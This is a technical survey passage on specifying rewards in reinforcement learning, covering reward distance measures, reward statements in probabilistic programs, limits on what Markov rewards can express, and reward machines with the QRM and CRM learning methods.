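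where S and S′ are random states and A is a random action. If someone shapes R, the averages change by just enough to cancel the bonus, so all shaped versions of a reward function have the same C. The second step takes a sample of transitions and computes the correlation ρ between the two standard versions. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. Path and Cliff are 0.27 apart.

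In a maze task, Gleave and colleagues measured the distance from the true reward to four learned ones, using transitions from random moves. Agents trained on the two closest rewards, at distances of 0.04 and 0.07, did about as well as agents trained on the true reward. Agents trained on the other two, at 0.57 and 0.78, did poorly. The same split appeared in a second maze with the wall moved.

They also built a reward function, Mirage, to make the measure give a misleadingly small distance. Mirage matches the true reward except near one spot, on the far side of the wall, which gives more reward than the goal. Random moves rarely reach that spot, so the distance was 0.02, although an agent trained on Mirage did about as badly as the worst of the other four. The distance rose to 0.40 when the sample came from a mixture of random and expert behaviour, which often got round the wall and then strayed,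 so the measure's reliability depends on the sample.

Sampling too widely also causes problems. The standard version C pairs states at random, so it includes jumps across the maze that no agent could make. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that a learned reward function can give inaccurate values for such transitions because its training data contained nothing like them.

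Gleave and colleagues prove that the loss from optimising the wrong reward is at most a constant times its distance from the true reward, but this guarantee is weak because the constant can be huge. On a grid of nine squares with four actions, uniform sampling and γ = 0.99, a distance of 0.01 can give a bound that exceeds the largest possible difference in return between two policies. *STARC* adds that the bound scales with the size of the rewards, which may be large even where all policies earn nearly the same return. Optimising a reward that is a small distance from the true one can then lose most of the difference in return between the best and worst policies.

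The distances in *STARC* use the transition probabilities of one particular environment. They are zero exactly when two reward functions order all its policies alike, and they give both lower and upper bounds on the worst-case loss. In a test on 49,152 pairs of random reward functions, one *STARC* distance had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual loss, against 0.78 for EPIC, which does not use the transition probabilities. *STARC* gains this accuracy by giving up coverage of all environments. Gleave and colleagues note that no distance that ignores the environment could give a lower bound on the loss, because even the worst reward function does no harm in a world where actions have no effect.

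### Formulas

Alur and colleagues define the meaning of a logical specification as a set of acceptable label sequences, so a policy's value is its probability of producing one of them. This requires no discount factor, and the scale is fixed. In any office, a value of 0.95 means that 19 runs in 20 succeed, whereas a return of 5 can't be interpreted without knowing the size of the rewards.

Two formulas mean the same if the same sequences satisfy them, as with "always not d" and "not eventually d". This definition doesn't depend on the environment, so equivalent formulas give every policy the same value in every environment. As with rewards, two formulas can give every policy the same value in one environment without being equivalent. In an office without decorations, the robot's coffee formula gives every policy the same value with or without its condition about decorations. Once somebody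 puts a vase on the floor, the two versions can give a policy different values.

### A reward statement inside a program

Rewards can also have a semantics in the most literal sense. Schröer and Katoen (2026), in *Highly Incremental*, add a statement `reward a` to a small programming language whose programs can toss coins. It adds the non-negative amount a to a running total, and the meaning of a program is the expected total. One of their examples is a web server that calls a database until the call succeeds. Each call takes a second and succeeds half the time:

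```
done := false
while (not done) {
    reward 1
    { done := true } [1/2] { skip }
}
```

The fourth line sets `done` to true with probability 1/2 and otherwise does nothing. Here the "reward" is the time spent.

To compute the expected total, one works backwards through the text. The weakest pre-expectation of a statement is the expected reward from just before it onwards, given the expected reward X from just after it. (The name comes from weakest preconditions, Edsger Dijkstra's method for ordinary programs.) There is one rule for each kind of statement:

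- For `reward a`, the result is a + X.
- For a choice that runs S₁ with probability p and S₂ otherwise, it is p times the result for S₁ plus (1 − p) times the result for S₂.
- For S₁ followed by S₂, work out S₂ first and use its result as the X for S₁.
- An assignment such as `done := true` replaces the variable in X by its new value.

Nothing follows the loop, so X is 0 once `done` is true. Let Y be the expected reward at the top of the loop while `done` is false. The coin toss leads to 0 or back to Y, so just before it the expected reward is ½ × 0 + ½ × Y. The reward statement adds 1, which gives

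Y = 1 + Y/2.

Y = 2 is a solution, and so is infinity, since the language allows infinite rewards. The rule for loops uses the smallest solution. Starting from 0 and applying the equation repeatedly gives 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, which approaches 2. The first line of the program sets `done` to false, so the whole program has value 2, which means the server takes two seconds on average.

This program contains chance but no decisions, so its text must already include the policy, along with the probabilities that a learner would not know. Batz, Kaminski and colleagues (2024) extend the theory in *J-P* to programs that leave some choices open. They prove that the highest and lowest expected rewards over all ways of making those choices are again the smallest solutions of such equations, even when rewards are infinite.

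A program in this language can specify how its rewards are added up. To discount rewards, Schröer and Katoen replace every `reward a` with `reward γ^τ · a; τ := τ + 1`, where τ is an extra variable that starts at 0. Exact rules also expose mistakes that are easy to overlook, such as measuring a loop's running time by counting rounds in a variable and collecting the count as a reward at the end. If the loop never ends, the program never reaches that reward and its value is 0, whereas a reward of 1 in each round correctly gives infinity.

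Programs with the same expected total can still differ in other ways. Suppose the server first spends half a second setting up a cache, after which each call succeeds with probability 2/3. The loop's equation becomes Y = 1 + Y/3, so Y = 1.5, and adding the half second makes the total 2 again. The two programs have the same meaning under the expected-reward semantics, but the variance of the running time is 2 without the cache and 0.75 with it. Someone who needs predictable response times would not treat them as interchangeable.

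Schröer and Katoen recover the difference with a telescoping sum like the one in the shaping proof. They replace `reward 1` with a reward of (τ + 1)² − τ², where τ is the total so far, and then increase τ by 1. The rewards in successive rounds are 1, 3, 5 and so on, adding up to the square of the number of rounds. Without the cache, the new program has an expected value of 6, and subtracting 4, the square of the original mean, gives the variance of 2. The method needs memory because each reward now depends on the total so far. Even a program that loops forever in a single state has infinitely many states once it must track τ.

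## Which tasks can a plain reward function not express?

In 2004 Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, stated what is now known as the reward hypothesis, which holds that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives. If this is true, numerical rewards can express every goal, even when they are awkward to write.

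The hypothesis doesn't specify what the reward may depend on, and it is easy to satisfy if the reward may depend on everything that has happened so far. Each possible history is assigned a utility, and the reward for each step is the utility after the step minus the utility before it. These differences telescope, as in the shaping proof, so a run's total reward is the utility of the whole run. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) describes this construction and its drawback, that computing the reward can require a complete memory of the past. Standard algorithms such as Q-learning assume a Markov reward, one that depends only on the current transition. The claim that Markov rewards can express every goal is much stronger, and it is false for most definitions of a goal.

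A plain reward function can express a goal that is just one policy that always takes the same action in the same state. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) gives such a reward function, which assigns +1 to the action the policy prescribes and −1 to any other. But a designer who can write this reward function already knows what to do in every state, so there is nothing left to learn.

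### Three definitions of a task

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind and must convey it to a reward-maximising learner, Bob. The environment and the discount factor are fixed. They consider three forms that Alice's task might take:

- **A set of acceptable policies.** A reward expresses the set if all the policies in it are optimal and all others are worse. In a looser version, acceptable policies may differ in return as long as each beats every unacceptable one.
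- An **ordering of policies**, which may leave some pairs unranked. The policies' average returns must agree with it.
- An **ordering of runs** of a fixed length, which the runs' returns must agree with. Alice might want Bob to reach the goal safely in under 30 steps or, failing that, a halfway point in under 20.

The policies here are deterministic. Abel and colleagues prove that each of the three forms includes tasks that no Markov reward can express, and the same small example shows this in every case.

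### One tea and one coffee

In their example, an agent has two states and two actions, and must take a different action in each state. For instance, suppose a robot passes two tables and leaves either tea or coffee on each. Its owner wants one tea and one coffee, in either order. Let t₁ and c₁ be the rewards for tea and coffee at the first table, and t₂ and c₂ those at the second.

| First table, second table | Acceptable? | Return |
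|---|---|---|
| Tea, coffee | Yes | t₁ + γc₂ |
| Coffee, tea | Yes | c₁ + γt₂ |
| Tea, tea | No | t₁ + γt₂ |
| Coffee, coffee | No | c₁ + γc₂ |

The returns of the two acceptable policies add up to t₁ + c₁ + γ(t₂ + c₂), and so do the returns of the two unacceptable ones. The acceptable policies therefore can't both have higher returns than both unacceptable ones, because their sum would then be higher too. If the acceptable policies are both optimal, the unacceptable ones must be optimal as well.

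This is because a Markov reward determines the best actions in each state separately, so any combination of best actions is an optimal policy. Of the 15 non-empty sets of these four policies, only nine consist of all the combinations of some choice of best actions for each state. The looser version allows four more, such as "anything but two coffees", for which a reward of 1 per tea is enough. No Markov reward can express the remaining two sets, "one of each drink" and "two of the same drink".

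The same problem arises on a grid when the task is to always move in the same direction, no matter which. Abel and colleagues prove that changing the discount factor or the transition probabilities would not let a reward function express the task in the two-state example.

They also give a less troubling example, in which the acceptable policy differs from an unacceptable one only in the action it takes in a state the agent never reaches. No reward function can separate the two, but Alice seems to have no reason to care.

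### An algorithm that finds a reward or rules one out

Given an environment and a task, an algorithm by Abel and colleagues computes a suitable reward or proves that none exists. A policy's average return is a weighted sum of the rewards, where each weight is the expected discounted number of times the policy takes a given action in a given state. For "tea, coffee" the weights are 1 for tea at the first table, γ for coffee at the second and 0 for the rest. So each requirement on the policies' returns is a linear equation or inequality in the unknown rewards, and linear programming can solve a system of these in polynomial time. The linear program finds rewards that make the acceptable policies equally good and better than the others by the largest possible margin. If the margin can't be positive, the task has no Markov reward.

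Comparing every pair of policies would take too long, since 30 states with three actions each already allow about 200 trillion policies. The algorithm therefore compares acceptable policies only with the fringe, Abel and colleagues' term for the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state. In this case, each policy differs from only 60 others in a single state. The fringe is enough because one can turn any policy into an optimal one by changing one action at a time without lowering the return. Starting from an unacceptable policy, this path must pass through the fringe before it enters the acceptable set. If every acceptable policy has a higher return than every fringe policy, it also has a higher return than the starting policy. In the example with the drinks, the fringe is "tea, tea" and "coffee, coffee", and no rewards give a positive margin.

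The algorithm needs the transition probabilities, which the designer of a learning agent usually doesn't have. It also requires that any number can be used as a reward. Abel and colleagues prove that, for orderings of policies, the problem becomes NP-hard if rewards must come from a finite list such as 0 and 1, so an efficient algorithm is unlikely to exist.

Abel and colleagues also consider designing one reward for several environments. Suppose a robot can move between two rooms by pressing buttons. In one building, button 1 keeps it where it is and button 2 sends it to the other room, while in a second building the wiring is reversed. The task is to press button 1 in room 1 and button 2 in room 2. Doing this keeps the robot in room 1 of the first building and room 2 of the second, so room 1 needs the higher reward in the first building and room 2 in the second. No single reward suits both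 buildings if rewards depend only on the state, as the proof assumes. If rewards can also depend on the action, a reward of 1 for pressing the prescribed button works in both. Abel and colleagues suspect that similar examples exist for rewards that depend on actions, but they don't give one.

One experiment ran the algorithm on small random environments, typically with four states, three actions and γ = 0.95, to estimate how common inexpressible tasks are. Each setting had 200 random sets of acceptable policies. In nearly every setting, some of the sets could not be expressed by any Markov reward, and the share that could fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. The looser version of the task was often expressible where the strict one was not. People don't choose tasks at random, so this experiment can't show how often a real designer would run into the problem.

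A second experiment used a textbook grid of 4 by 3 squares with a flag, a fire and a wall, where the agent slips sideways 35% of the time. The two acceptable policies were extremely cautious: next to the fire, the agent chooses a direction from which it cannot slip into the fire, and waits for a slip to carry it onwards. In 50 runs of 250 short episodes each, Q-learning quickly found one of these policies with the algorithm's reward. With the usual reward of +1 for the flag and −1 for the fire, it settled on slightly different behaviour. The comparison favours the algorithm's reward because that reward was computed from the policies the learner had to find.

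### Conditions on preferences

Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, describe these results in terms close to those of programming languages, with rewards as the syntax and preferences over behaviour as the meaning. Their informal restatement of the 2021 theorem is too strong. They state that every finite environment has inexpressible tasks, but in an environment with only one state, a Markov reward can make any set of actions optimal.

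Instead of looking for counterexamples, Bowling and colleagues ask which preferences a Markov reward can represent. They start from a person's preferences over gambles on finite histories and prove that five conditions are jointly necessary and sufficient:

1. Completeness: given any two gambles, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
2. Transitivity: a person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
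3. Independence: a person who prefers A to B also prefers a gamble between A and C to a gamble with the same odds between B and C.
4. Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
5. Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same transition t in front of two futures multiplies the difference in value between them by a factor γ(t) from 0 to 1.

The first four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's work in the 1940s. They guarantee a utility u whose average ranks all gambles correctly. With this utility, the fifth condition becomes

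u(t followed by A) − u(t followed by B) = γ(t) [u(A) − u(B)].

Now let B be the empty history, with utility 0, and write r(t) for the utility of t alone. This gives

u(t followed by A) = r(t) + γ(t) u(A),

which is a discounted return with the Markov reward r. The discount may vary from one transition to another. A constant γ requires the stricter condition that the factor be the same for every transition.

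The owner who wants one tea and one coffee violates the fifth condition, because the better continuation is coffee after tea and tea after coffee. A factor between 0 and 1 can weaken a preference or remove it but can't reverse it. Wanting one of each isn't irrational, so the fifth condition is best read as describing what Markov rewards can express, not as a standard that sensible goals must meet.

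The other conditions are disputable too. Completeness fails for someone who has no view on how to weigh justice against mercy, which is different from being indifferent. Independence conflicts with limits on averages. Suppose a robot must use at most 10 units of energy a day on average and should otherwise deliver as many parcels as possible:

| Plan | Parcels | Energy | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
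| A | 8 | 10 | Yes |
| B | 20 | 14 | No |
| C | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| Coin toss between A and C | 5 | 6 | Yes |
| Coin toss between B and C | 11 | 8 | Yes |

The owner prefers A to B, but prefers a coin toss between B and C to one between A and C, which violates independence. An owner whose energy contract caps average use would find these preferences reasonable. Bowling and colleagues show that such constraints can also violate continuity.

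*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) applies this argument to living things. An animal's temperature and blood sugar have lethal limits, so staying within them is a minimum to satisfy, not a quantity to maximise, and the paper concludes that no single reward can represent such a goal. But the argument works only for limits on averages, and a single lethal temperature kills an animal whatever its average temperature. The probability of survival is the average of a score that is 1 for survival and 0 for death, which a reward can represent.

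Continuity fails for anyone who regards some outcome as infinitely bad. Melvin Hausner showed in 1954 that without continuity, utilities become lists of numbers, compared by their first entries, then by their second if the first are equal, and so on. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) studies a "safety first" condition, under which any chance of the unsafe outcome, however small, is worse than none. The list then has two entries: the agent first maximises the probability of staying safe and uses ordinary reward only to break ties. The paper shows that optimal policies keep many of their convenient properties in this setting but lose them under limits on averages.

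Few people hold such preferences consistently, since a robot that followed them would give up any number of deliveries to reduce a risk by one in a billion. In a known environment with finitely many deterministic policies, a large enough penalty gives the same ranking of policies. The penalty needed depends on the environment, which is the problem Littman and colleagues raised with the slip example.

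Independence also seems to rule out the common technique of giving the agent a bonus for acting randomly so that it keeps exploring. Under independence, tossing a coin between two options can't be better than both. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) resolves the conflict by applying independence only to chance in the environment, not to the agent's own randomness, and the bonus then follows from the axioms.

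### Several objectives, risk and keeping options open

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) examines three families of tasks that people might actually set. It requires a reward to rank all policies correctly, including random ones.

A Markov reward can't express some tasks that combine several objectives. Suppose a robot delivers to two departments, and its owner scores it by the average service to the worse-served one. Serving only one department scores 0, while tossing a coin before each delivery gives each department half of the deliveries and scores ½. Under any Markov reward, the return of the coin-tossing policy lies between the returns of the two policies that serve only one department, so it can't exceed both. Skalse and Abate prove that a Markov reward can reproduce a ranking based on several rewards only if some fixed weighted sum of those rewards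 gives the same ranking. This rules out maximising the worst score and, in general, strict priorities and thresholds.

A plain reward function also cannot always express aversion to risk. Most people would rather have $900,000 for certain than a 50% chance of $2,000,000. For a single choice, a designer can reward each prize according to how much it is worth to the person. When money accumulates over a run, however, the right reward for a payment can depend on earlier payments. If a total is worth its square root, for example, the first million dollars are worth 1,000 and the second million only another 414. Skalse and Abate prove that, for γ of at least 0.5, if two Markov rewards put all runs in the same order, their returns differ only by a scale factor and an added constant. So no Markov reward can produce a return that is the square root or logarithm of another Markov reward's return.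 The theorem covers all sequences of states and actions, including those the environment does not allow. The restriction does not apply if the environment is a tree, in which only one path leads to each state.

The last family, modal tasks, concerns what the agent could do. For example, a robot may have to "always be able to get back to the charger". It never has to go back, but it must not let a door lock behind it if there is no other route back. In any one known environment, a designer can list the states with no way back and penalise them. Skalse and Abate prove that no single ordinary reward function can express such a task in every environment, unless the task doesn't really depend on the transition probabilities. Making the list by hand also defeats the purpose of a learner meant to cope with unknown surroundings. LTL doesn't help, since its formulas describe only what happens in a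 run. Modal tasks are useful in practice because an agent that avoids risky states, and not just unsafe ones, may cope better when its training simulator understates a danger.

### Does any formalism cover everything?

If Markov rewards are too weak, one might look for a replacement that can express everything. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compared 17 ways of stating an objective. For each of the 289 ordered pairs, they proved whether the first can express every ranking of policies that the second can, in every finite environment. They considered only policies that depend on the current state. Some of the distinctions that common formalisms miss are simple:

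| Formalism | Score of a policy | What it cannot express |
|---|---|---|
| Linear temporal logic | Probability that the formula is true | A strict ranking of three deterministic policies in an environment without chance |
| Limit-average reward | Long-run average reward per step | A preference between policies that differ only early on |
| Markov reward, or a reward machine | Average discounted return | A score that jumps when the policy changes by an arbitrarily small amount |
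| Any function that scores whole runs | Average score | "Succeed at least half the time", with no credit for doing better |

The first limitation arises because each policy produces a single run when nothing is random. That run scores 1 or 0, so at least two of the three policies must tie.

Five of the more practical formalisms are mutually incomparable, meaning that each can express a ranking that none of the other four can. They are linear temporal logic, limit-average reward, reward machines, rewards with an added term for how the agent randomises, and non-linear functions of the average discounted return.

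One of the 17 formalisms dominates the rest, but only by definition, since it consists of writing out the ranking of all policies. Subramani and colleagues conclude that no formalism is both dominantly expressive and straightforward to optimise. Their proofs support the claim about expressiveness, but the claim about optimisation is an informed judgement, because they did not study how hard each formalism is to optimise. Some of the more expressive formalisms also need impractical amounts of detail. For example, one that combines several average returns in an arbitrary way needs a separate reward function for every possible transition to reach its full expressive power, or 324 reward functions on a grid of nine squares with four actions.

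### Adding memory to the state

A Markov reward can express both tasks if the state records more of the history. If the state at the second table records which drink is on the first, the reward can be 1 for leaving the other drink. If the state records the total so far, the reward can be the increase in the square root of that total. In principle this works for every task that scores each run separately and then averages the scores, because the state can store the whole history.

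Adding memory to the state enlarges the state space. A robot that must visit ten rooms in any order has to remember which ones it has visited, which multiplies the number of states by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Storing every action of a 20-step run with four possible actions per step gives about a trillion possible histories. Running totals also add many states. *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) handles risk aversion by adding the accumulated cost to the state. If each step's cost is between 0 and 1, the total after 100 steps can be any number from 0 to 100, and rounding it to the nearest hundredth still leaves about 10,000 values for each original state. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025) similarly adds the remaining budget to the state, and needs an extra assumption to keep the computation manageable.

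Even a correct reward on the larger state space can be hard to learn from. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a driver whose company reimburses travel costs up to a limit. The state includes the money left. The driver gets a reward only on arrival, and that reward is negative if the trip went over budget. This specifies the right policy, but until the learner discovers how to stay within budget, every arrival brings a negative reward, so it may learn to avoid arriving.

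Memory doesn't help when success depends on all the possible runs together, because no single run contains the necessary information. Examples are "succeed at least half the time" and the limit on average energy use. A harder case is an owner who scores policies by their average total minus three times the variance. Suppose a robot first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses whether to add 0 or 1. Always adding 1 gives an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25, for a score of 0.75. Choosing the opposite of the first number always gives a total of 1, for a score of 1. Bowling and colleagues treat an example of this kind as repairable by adding to the state. Including the first number in the state does let a Markov reward make the best policy optimal, but no such reward can reproduce the owner's whole ranking. A certain total of 1 scores 1 and a certain total of 0 scores 0, yet a coin toss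 between them scores 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25, whereas an average of scores for individual runs would have to lie between 0 and 1.

Any extra state added to the reward function's input also has to be computed. For the robot that must be able to return to its charger, a designer could add a bit that says whether a way back exists, but something has to compute that bit from a map of the building. In the extreme case, a designer could add a bit that turns to 1 when the task is complete and give a reward of 1 at that moment. The reward function is then trivial for any task that a run either completes or doesn't, but the real specification is the rule that sets the bit, and somebody still has to write that rule in some language. A reward machine, for instance, states it as a finite automaton. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) explains that the automaton's memory turns a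 history-dependent reward back into a Markov one.

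## How do reward machines add memory, and what does the learner gain from seeing them?

Suppose a care robot should make sure that a patient takes a pill exactly once every eight hours. Its reward can't depend on the current transition alone, because nothing in that transition shows when the patient took the last pill. *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues, 2006) lists this among several tasks that need rewards based on history. Researchers had been writing such rewards in logic since the 1990s. The inventors of reward machines wrote them as finite automata instead, and also gave the learning algorithm access to the automaton's structure.

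### Rewards written in past-time logic

In 1996 Fahiem Bacchus, Craig Boutilier and Adam Grove proposed attaching numbers to formulas about the past. A reward function is then a list of formula-number pairs, and at every step the agent receives the sum of the numbers whose formulas are true. The formulas are written in a version of LTL whose temporal operators refer to the past. "Once c" is true if c is true now or was true at some earlier step, and "previously f" is true if f was true one step ago.

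Thiébaux's *Representing Rewards with PLTL* (2006) gives examples in which small changes to the formula have large effects:

- (f : r) gives a reward of r whenever f is true.
- (once f : r) gives r at every step from the first time f is true.
- (f ∧ ¬previously once f : r) gives r only the first time.

For the office robot, let D stand for "o ∧ once c", meaning the robot is at the office and has been to the coffee. The pair (D ∧ ¬once d ∧ ¬previously once D : 1) gives a reward of 1 for the first delivery if the robot has not broken a decoration. Without ¬previously once D, the robot could stand in the office and collect 1 at every step.

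Standard MDP algorithms can't handle such a reward directly, so Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove gave an algorithm that adds enough information to each state to make the reward Markov. If only the first achievement of a goal counts, one extra bit is enough. The hard part is adding no more than necessary. For the office robot, a crude translation could store three bits, one each for "once c", "once d" and "once D". These have eight combinations, but the task needs only four states: no coffee yet, coffee in hand, done and failed.

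The 1996 translation does a lot of computation to produce a small MDP. A second, from 1997, is fast but crude, and suits planners that can ignore irrelevant information. Thiébaux and colleagues added a third, which creates the extra states only as the planner reaches them, so a planner with little time doesn't spend it creating states for parts of the problem it never explores.

All three translations were meant for planners, which are given the transition probabilities. A learner isn't given them, but it could be given the reward function, since somebody wrote it.

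### The office task as a machine

Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018), in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning*, write the four situations directly as the states of an automaton. In its simple form, a reward machine consists of:

- a finite set U of machine states, including a start state u₀
- a state update δᵤ(u, σ), which gives the next machine state when the machine is in state u and σ is the set of propositions now true
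- a reward output δᵣ(u, σ), which gives a number

The machine for the office task is:

| Machine state | Propositions now true | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coffee (start) | d | Failed | 0 |
| No coffee | c but not d | Coffee | 0 |
| No coffee | neither c nor d | No coffee | 0 |
| Coffee | d | Failed | 0 |
| Coffee | o but not d | Done | 1 |
| Coffee | neither o nor d | Coffee | 0 |
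| Done or failed | anything | No change | 0 |

Suppose the labels along a run are nothing, o, nothing, c, nothing, o. The machine stays in "no coffee" for three steps, even though the robot visits the office on the second. It moves to "coffee" on the fourth step, stays there on the fifth, and moves to "done" on the sixth with a reward of 1. If the robot entered the office from the same corridor square both times, the same transition earned 0 the first time and 1 the second, which is impossible with a Markov reward defined on the squares alone.

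The reward becomes Markov once the state is a pair (s, u) of a square and a machine state. In this product MDP, the environment moves at random as before and the machine follows with certainty:

p′((s′, u′) | (s, u), a) = p(s′ | s, a) if u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s′)), and 0 otherwise,

where L is the labelling function. Every policy has the same average return in the product MDP as it has with the machine. If the floor has 100 squares, the product has 400 states. In the 2020 version of the machine, "done" and "failed" end the episode, which leaves 200 states in which the robot has to make a decision. From the same corridor square, it can now head for the coffee in one state and for the office in the other.

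In the general form, a machine state outputs a function that computes the reward from the transition, instead of a number. The reward can then include, for example, a penalty for the force a robot applies to its joints. An ordinary Markov reward function is a reward machine with one state.

The table follows the 2020 version of the machine. In the 2018 version, unlike the 2020 version, a robot that brings coffee to the office succeeds even if it breaks a decoration in the same step. The LTL formula for the office task also allows this, since "not d until o" doesn't require d to be false at the moment o becomes true. The two machines therefore have different meanings, but they give the same rewards on a floor where no square has both an office and a decoration.

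For finite machines, a computer can check such an equivalence given the transitions the environment allows. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) bounds the length of the runs it has to check. When both machines run alongside the environment, each step has a triple consisting of the environment state and the two machine states. If a run that exposes a difference visits the same triple twice, cutting out the loop leaves a shorter run that still exposes it. The shortest such run therefore has at most 100 × 4 × 4 = 1,600 steps for two four-state machines on a floor of 100 squares.

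### Learning from what would have happened

Q-learning on the product MDP can learn the office task, but it treats the reward as a black box. A robot that enters the office without coffee receives 0 and learns only that this step does not get it coffee. If the learner has the machine's table, it can also work out that the same step would have earned 1 if the robot had been carrying coffee.

Toro Icarte and colleagues' algorithm, Q-learning for reward machines (QRM), uses this after every step:

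1. The robot takes action a in square s and arrives in s′, and the labelling function returns a label σ.
2. For every machine state u, including those the machine is not in, the learner looks up the next state u′ = δᵤ(u, σ) and the reward r = δᵣ(u, σ).
3. It moves each entry q(s, u, a) a little towards r + γ max q(s′, u′, a′), or towards r alone if u′ ends the episode.

Suppose all entries start at 0, each update moves an entry halfway to its target, and γ = 0.9. A robot without coffee steps east into the office. Its entry for that step without coffee stays at 0, but its entry for the same step with coffee rises to 0.5. Later, still without coffee, the robot moves from a neighbouring square onto the square where it took that step. The target for this move with coffee is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so that entry rises to 0.225. By the time the robot first finds the coffee, its entries may already lead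 it to the office.

These imagined experiences are as accurate as real ones because the probability of moving from s to s′ doesn't depend on the machine state, and the table determines the next machine state and the reward. Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that the method converges to an optimal policy under the same condition as ordinary Q-learning. The argument would fail if the probability of moving from s to s′ did depend on the machine state. For example, if a full cup made the robot slip more often, the environment's state would have to record whether the robot is carrying one.

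QRM needs an algorithm, such as Q-learning, that can learn about one policy from data that another policy produced. In their 2020 paper, Toro Icarte and colleagues reformulated QRM as "counterfactual experiences for reward machines" (CRM), which adds the imagined transitions to the learner's data. When the values are stored in tables, the two versions are identical. With neural networks, QRM trains a separate network for each machine state, while CRM trains one network that takes the machine state as an input.

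The robot can also learn about other tasks from a single step. Three of the 2018 paper's example tasks (delivering coffee, patrolling four locations, and delivering both coffee and mail) have machines with 4, 4 and 5 states. The learner keeps one table per state, 13 in all, and updates all of them after every step, so a robot that passes the office on patrol also gets better at deliveries.

### Solving the machine first

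The 2020 paper also uses the machine to generate shaping bonuses automatically. It treats the machine as a small decision problem in which the agent can make any label true at will, and computes the value of each machine state from

v(u) = max over σ of [δᵣ(u, σ) + γ v(δᵤ(u, σ))].

In the office machine with γ = 0.9, the value is 1 for "coffee", because one more step can earn the reward, and 0.9 for "no coffee". Terminal states have value 0. The potential of each state is then Φ = −v, and the usual formula γΦ(u′) − Φ(u) gives the bonuses in the middle column:

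| Event | Bonus with Φ = −v | Bonus with Φ = v |
|---|---|---|
| Moving about without coffee | 0.09 | −0.09 |
| Picking up the coffee | 0 | 0 |
| Moving about with coffee | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| Delivering it (the task itself adds 1) | 1 | −1 |
| Breaking a decoration without coffee | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| Breaking a decoration with coffee | 1 | −1 |

Toro Icarte and colleagues say the minus sign encourages progress, since the robot earns slightly more per step once it has the coffee. They also point out a drawback, which is that the robot gets an immediate bonus of 0.9 or 1 for breaking a decoration. The opposite sign looks better for a short-sighted learner, because it penalises delay and breakage but not progress. Neither sign changes which policies are optimal, as with all shaping of this form.

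Solving the reward machine alone gives only rough guidance, because the machine contains no map of the environment. The potential is the same whether the coffee is three squares away or thirty.

### The first experiments

In the 2018 experiments, the learner practised several tasks in turn. The baselines were Q-learning on the product MDP and two hierarchical methods, which learn a separate skill for reaching each kind of place and choose among the skills. QRM quickly learned to solve all four office tasks optimally. Q-learning had not found an optimal policy when training ended after about 50,000 steps, and the hierarchical methods settled on worse policies. The results were similar for ten tasks in a grid world based on Minecraft, such as collecting wood and iron in either order and then using a factory to make a bridge.

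The hierarchical methods can miss the best policy because they train each skill to finish as soon as possible. The skill "get coffee" goes to the nearest coffee machine, even if one slightly further away is much closer to the office. The 2020 paper derives such skills automatically, one for each possible move between machine states. Its hierarchical method often learned faster than CRM at first but then settled on worse policies.

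The 2020 paper repeated the office experiment with 60 runs, and CRM again beat Q-learning on the product, though by less when the robot had only one task to learn. In the Minecraft-like world, where rewards are rarer, Toro Icarte and colleagues call Q-learning alone hopeless. Automatic shaping helped both Q-learning and CRM in the grid worlds but not in continuous domains, such as one where the agent had to touch balls bouncing in a box in a given order of colours.

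Two tasks with a simulated running robot show when counterfactual experience helps. The robot, HalfCheetah, has six joints and chooses how much force to apply to each. In the first task, it had to run back and forth between two points as often as possible in 1,000 steps, earning a reward of 1,000 for each lap. By the end of training, it averaged nine laps with CRM, which uses counterfactual experience, and about six with the hierarchical method, which made it run past each point at full speed before turning round. Without either method, the same learning algorithm was still no better than random after 30 million steps and more than three days of computation.

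In the second task, the robot had to run past a series of markers, and only the last gave a large reward. The hierarchical method did best, reaching the end in under 90 steps. CRM was unreliable and took 120 steps in some runs. A robot trying to reach one end of a track may stumble upon the other end, which gives it useful experience for the return leg. But when only the final marker brings the large reward, the robot has to get there before experience from any machine state, real or imagined, can help.

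These methods need less experience but more computation, because every step triggers an update for every machine state. With ten tasks in the Minecraft-like world, a run took 49 minutes with CRM and 1.3 minutes with plain Q-learning. The extra computation is worthwhile for a physical robot, whose attempts are slow and wear out parts, but less clearly worthwhile in a fast simulator.

### How much the structure saves

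Since 2023, researchers have put bounds on these savings. Some of these bounds are on regret, the reward the best policy would have collected during training minus the reward the learner collected. In *Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret*, Bourel, Jonsson and colleagues (2024) extend their 2023 bounds for ordinary reward machines to machines whose transitions may be random. For example, a card may need several swipes to open a door. The learner sees the machine's current state but has to estimate the transition probabilities.

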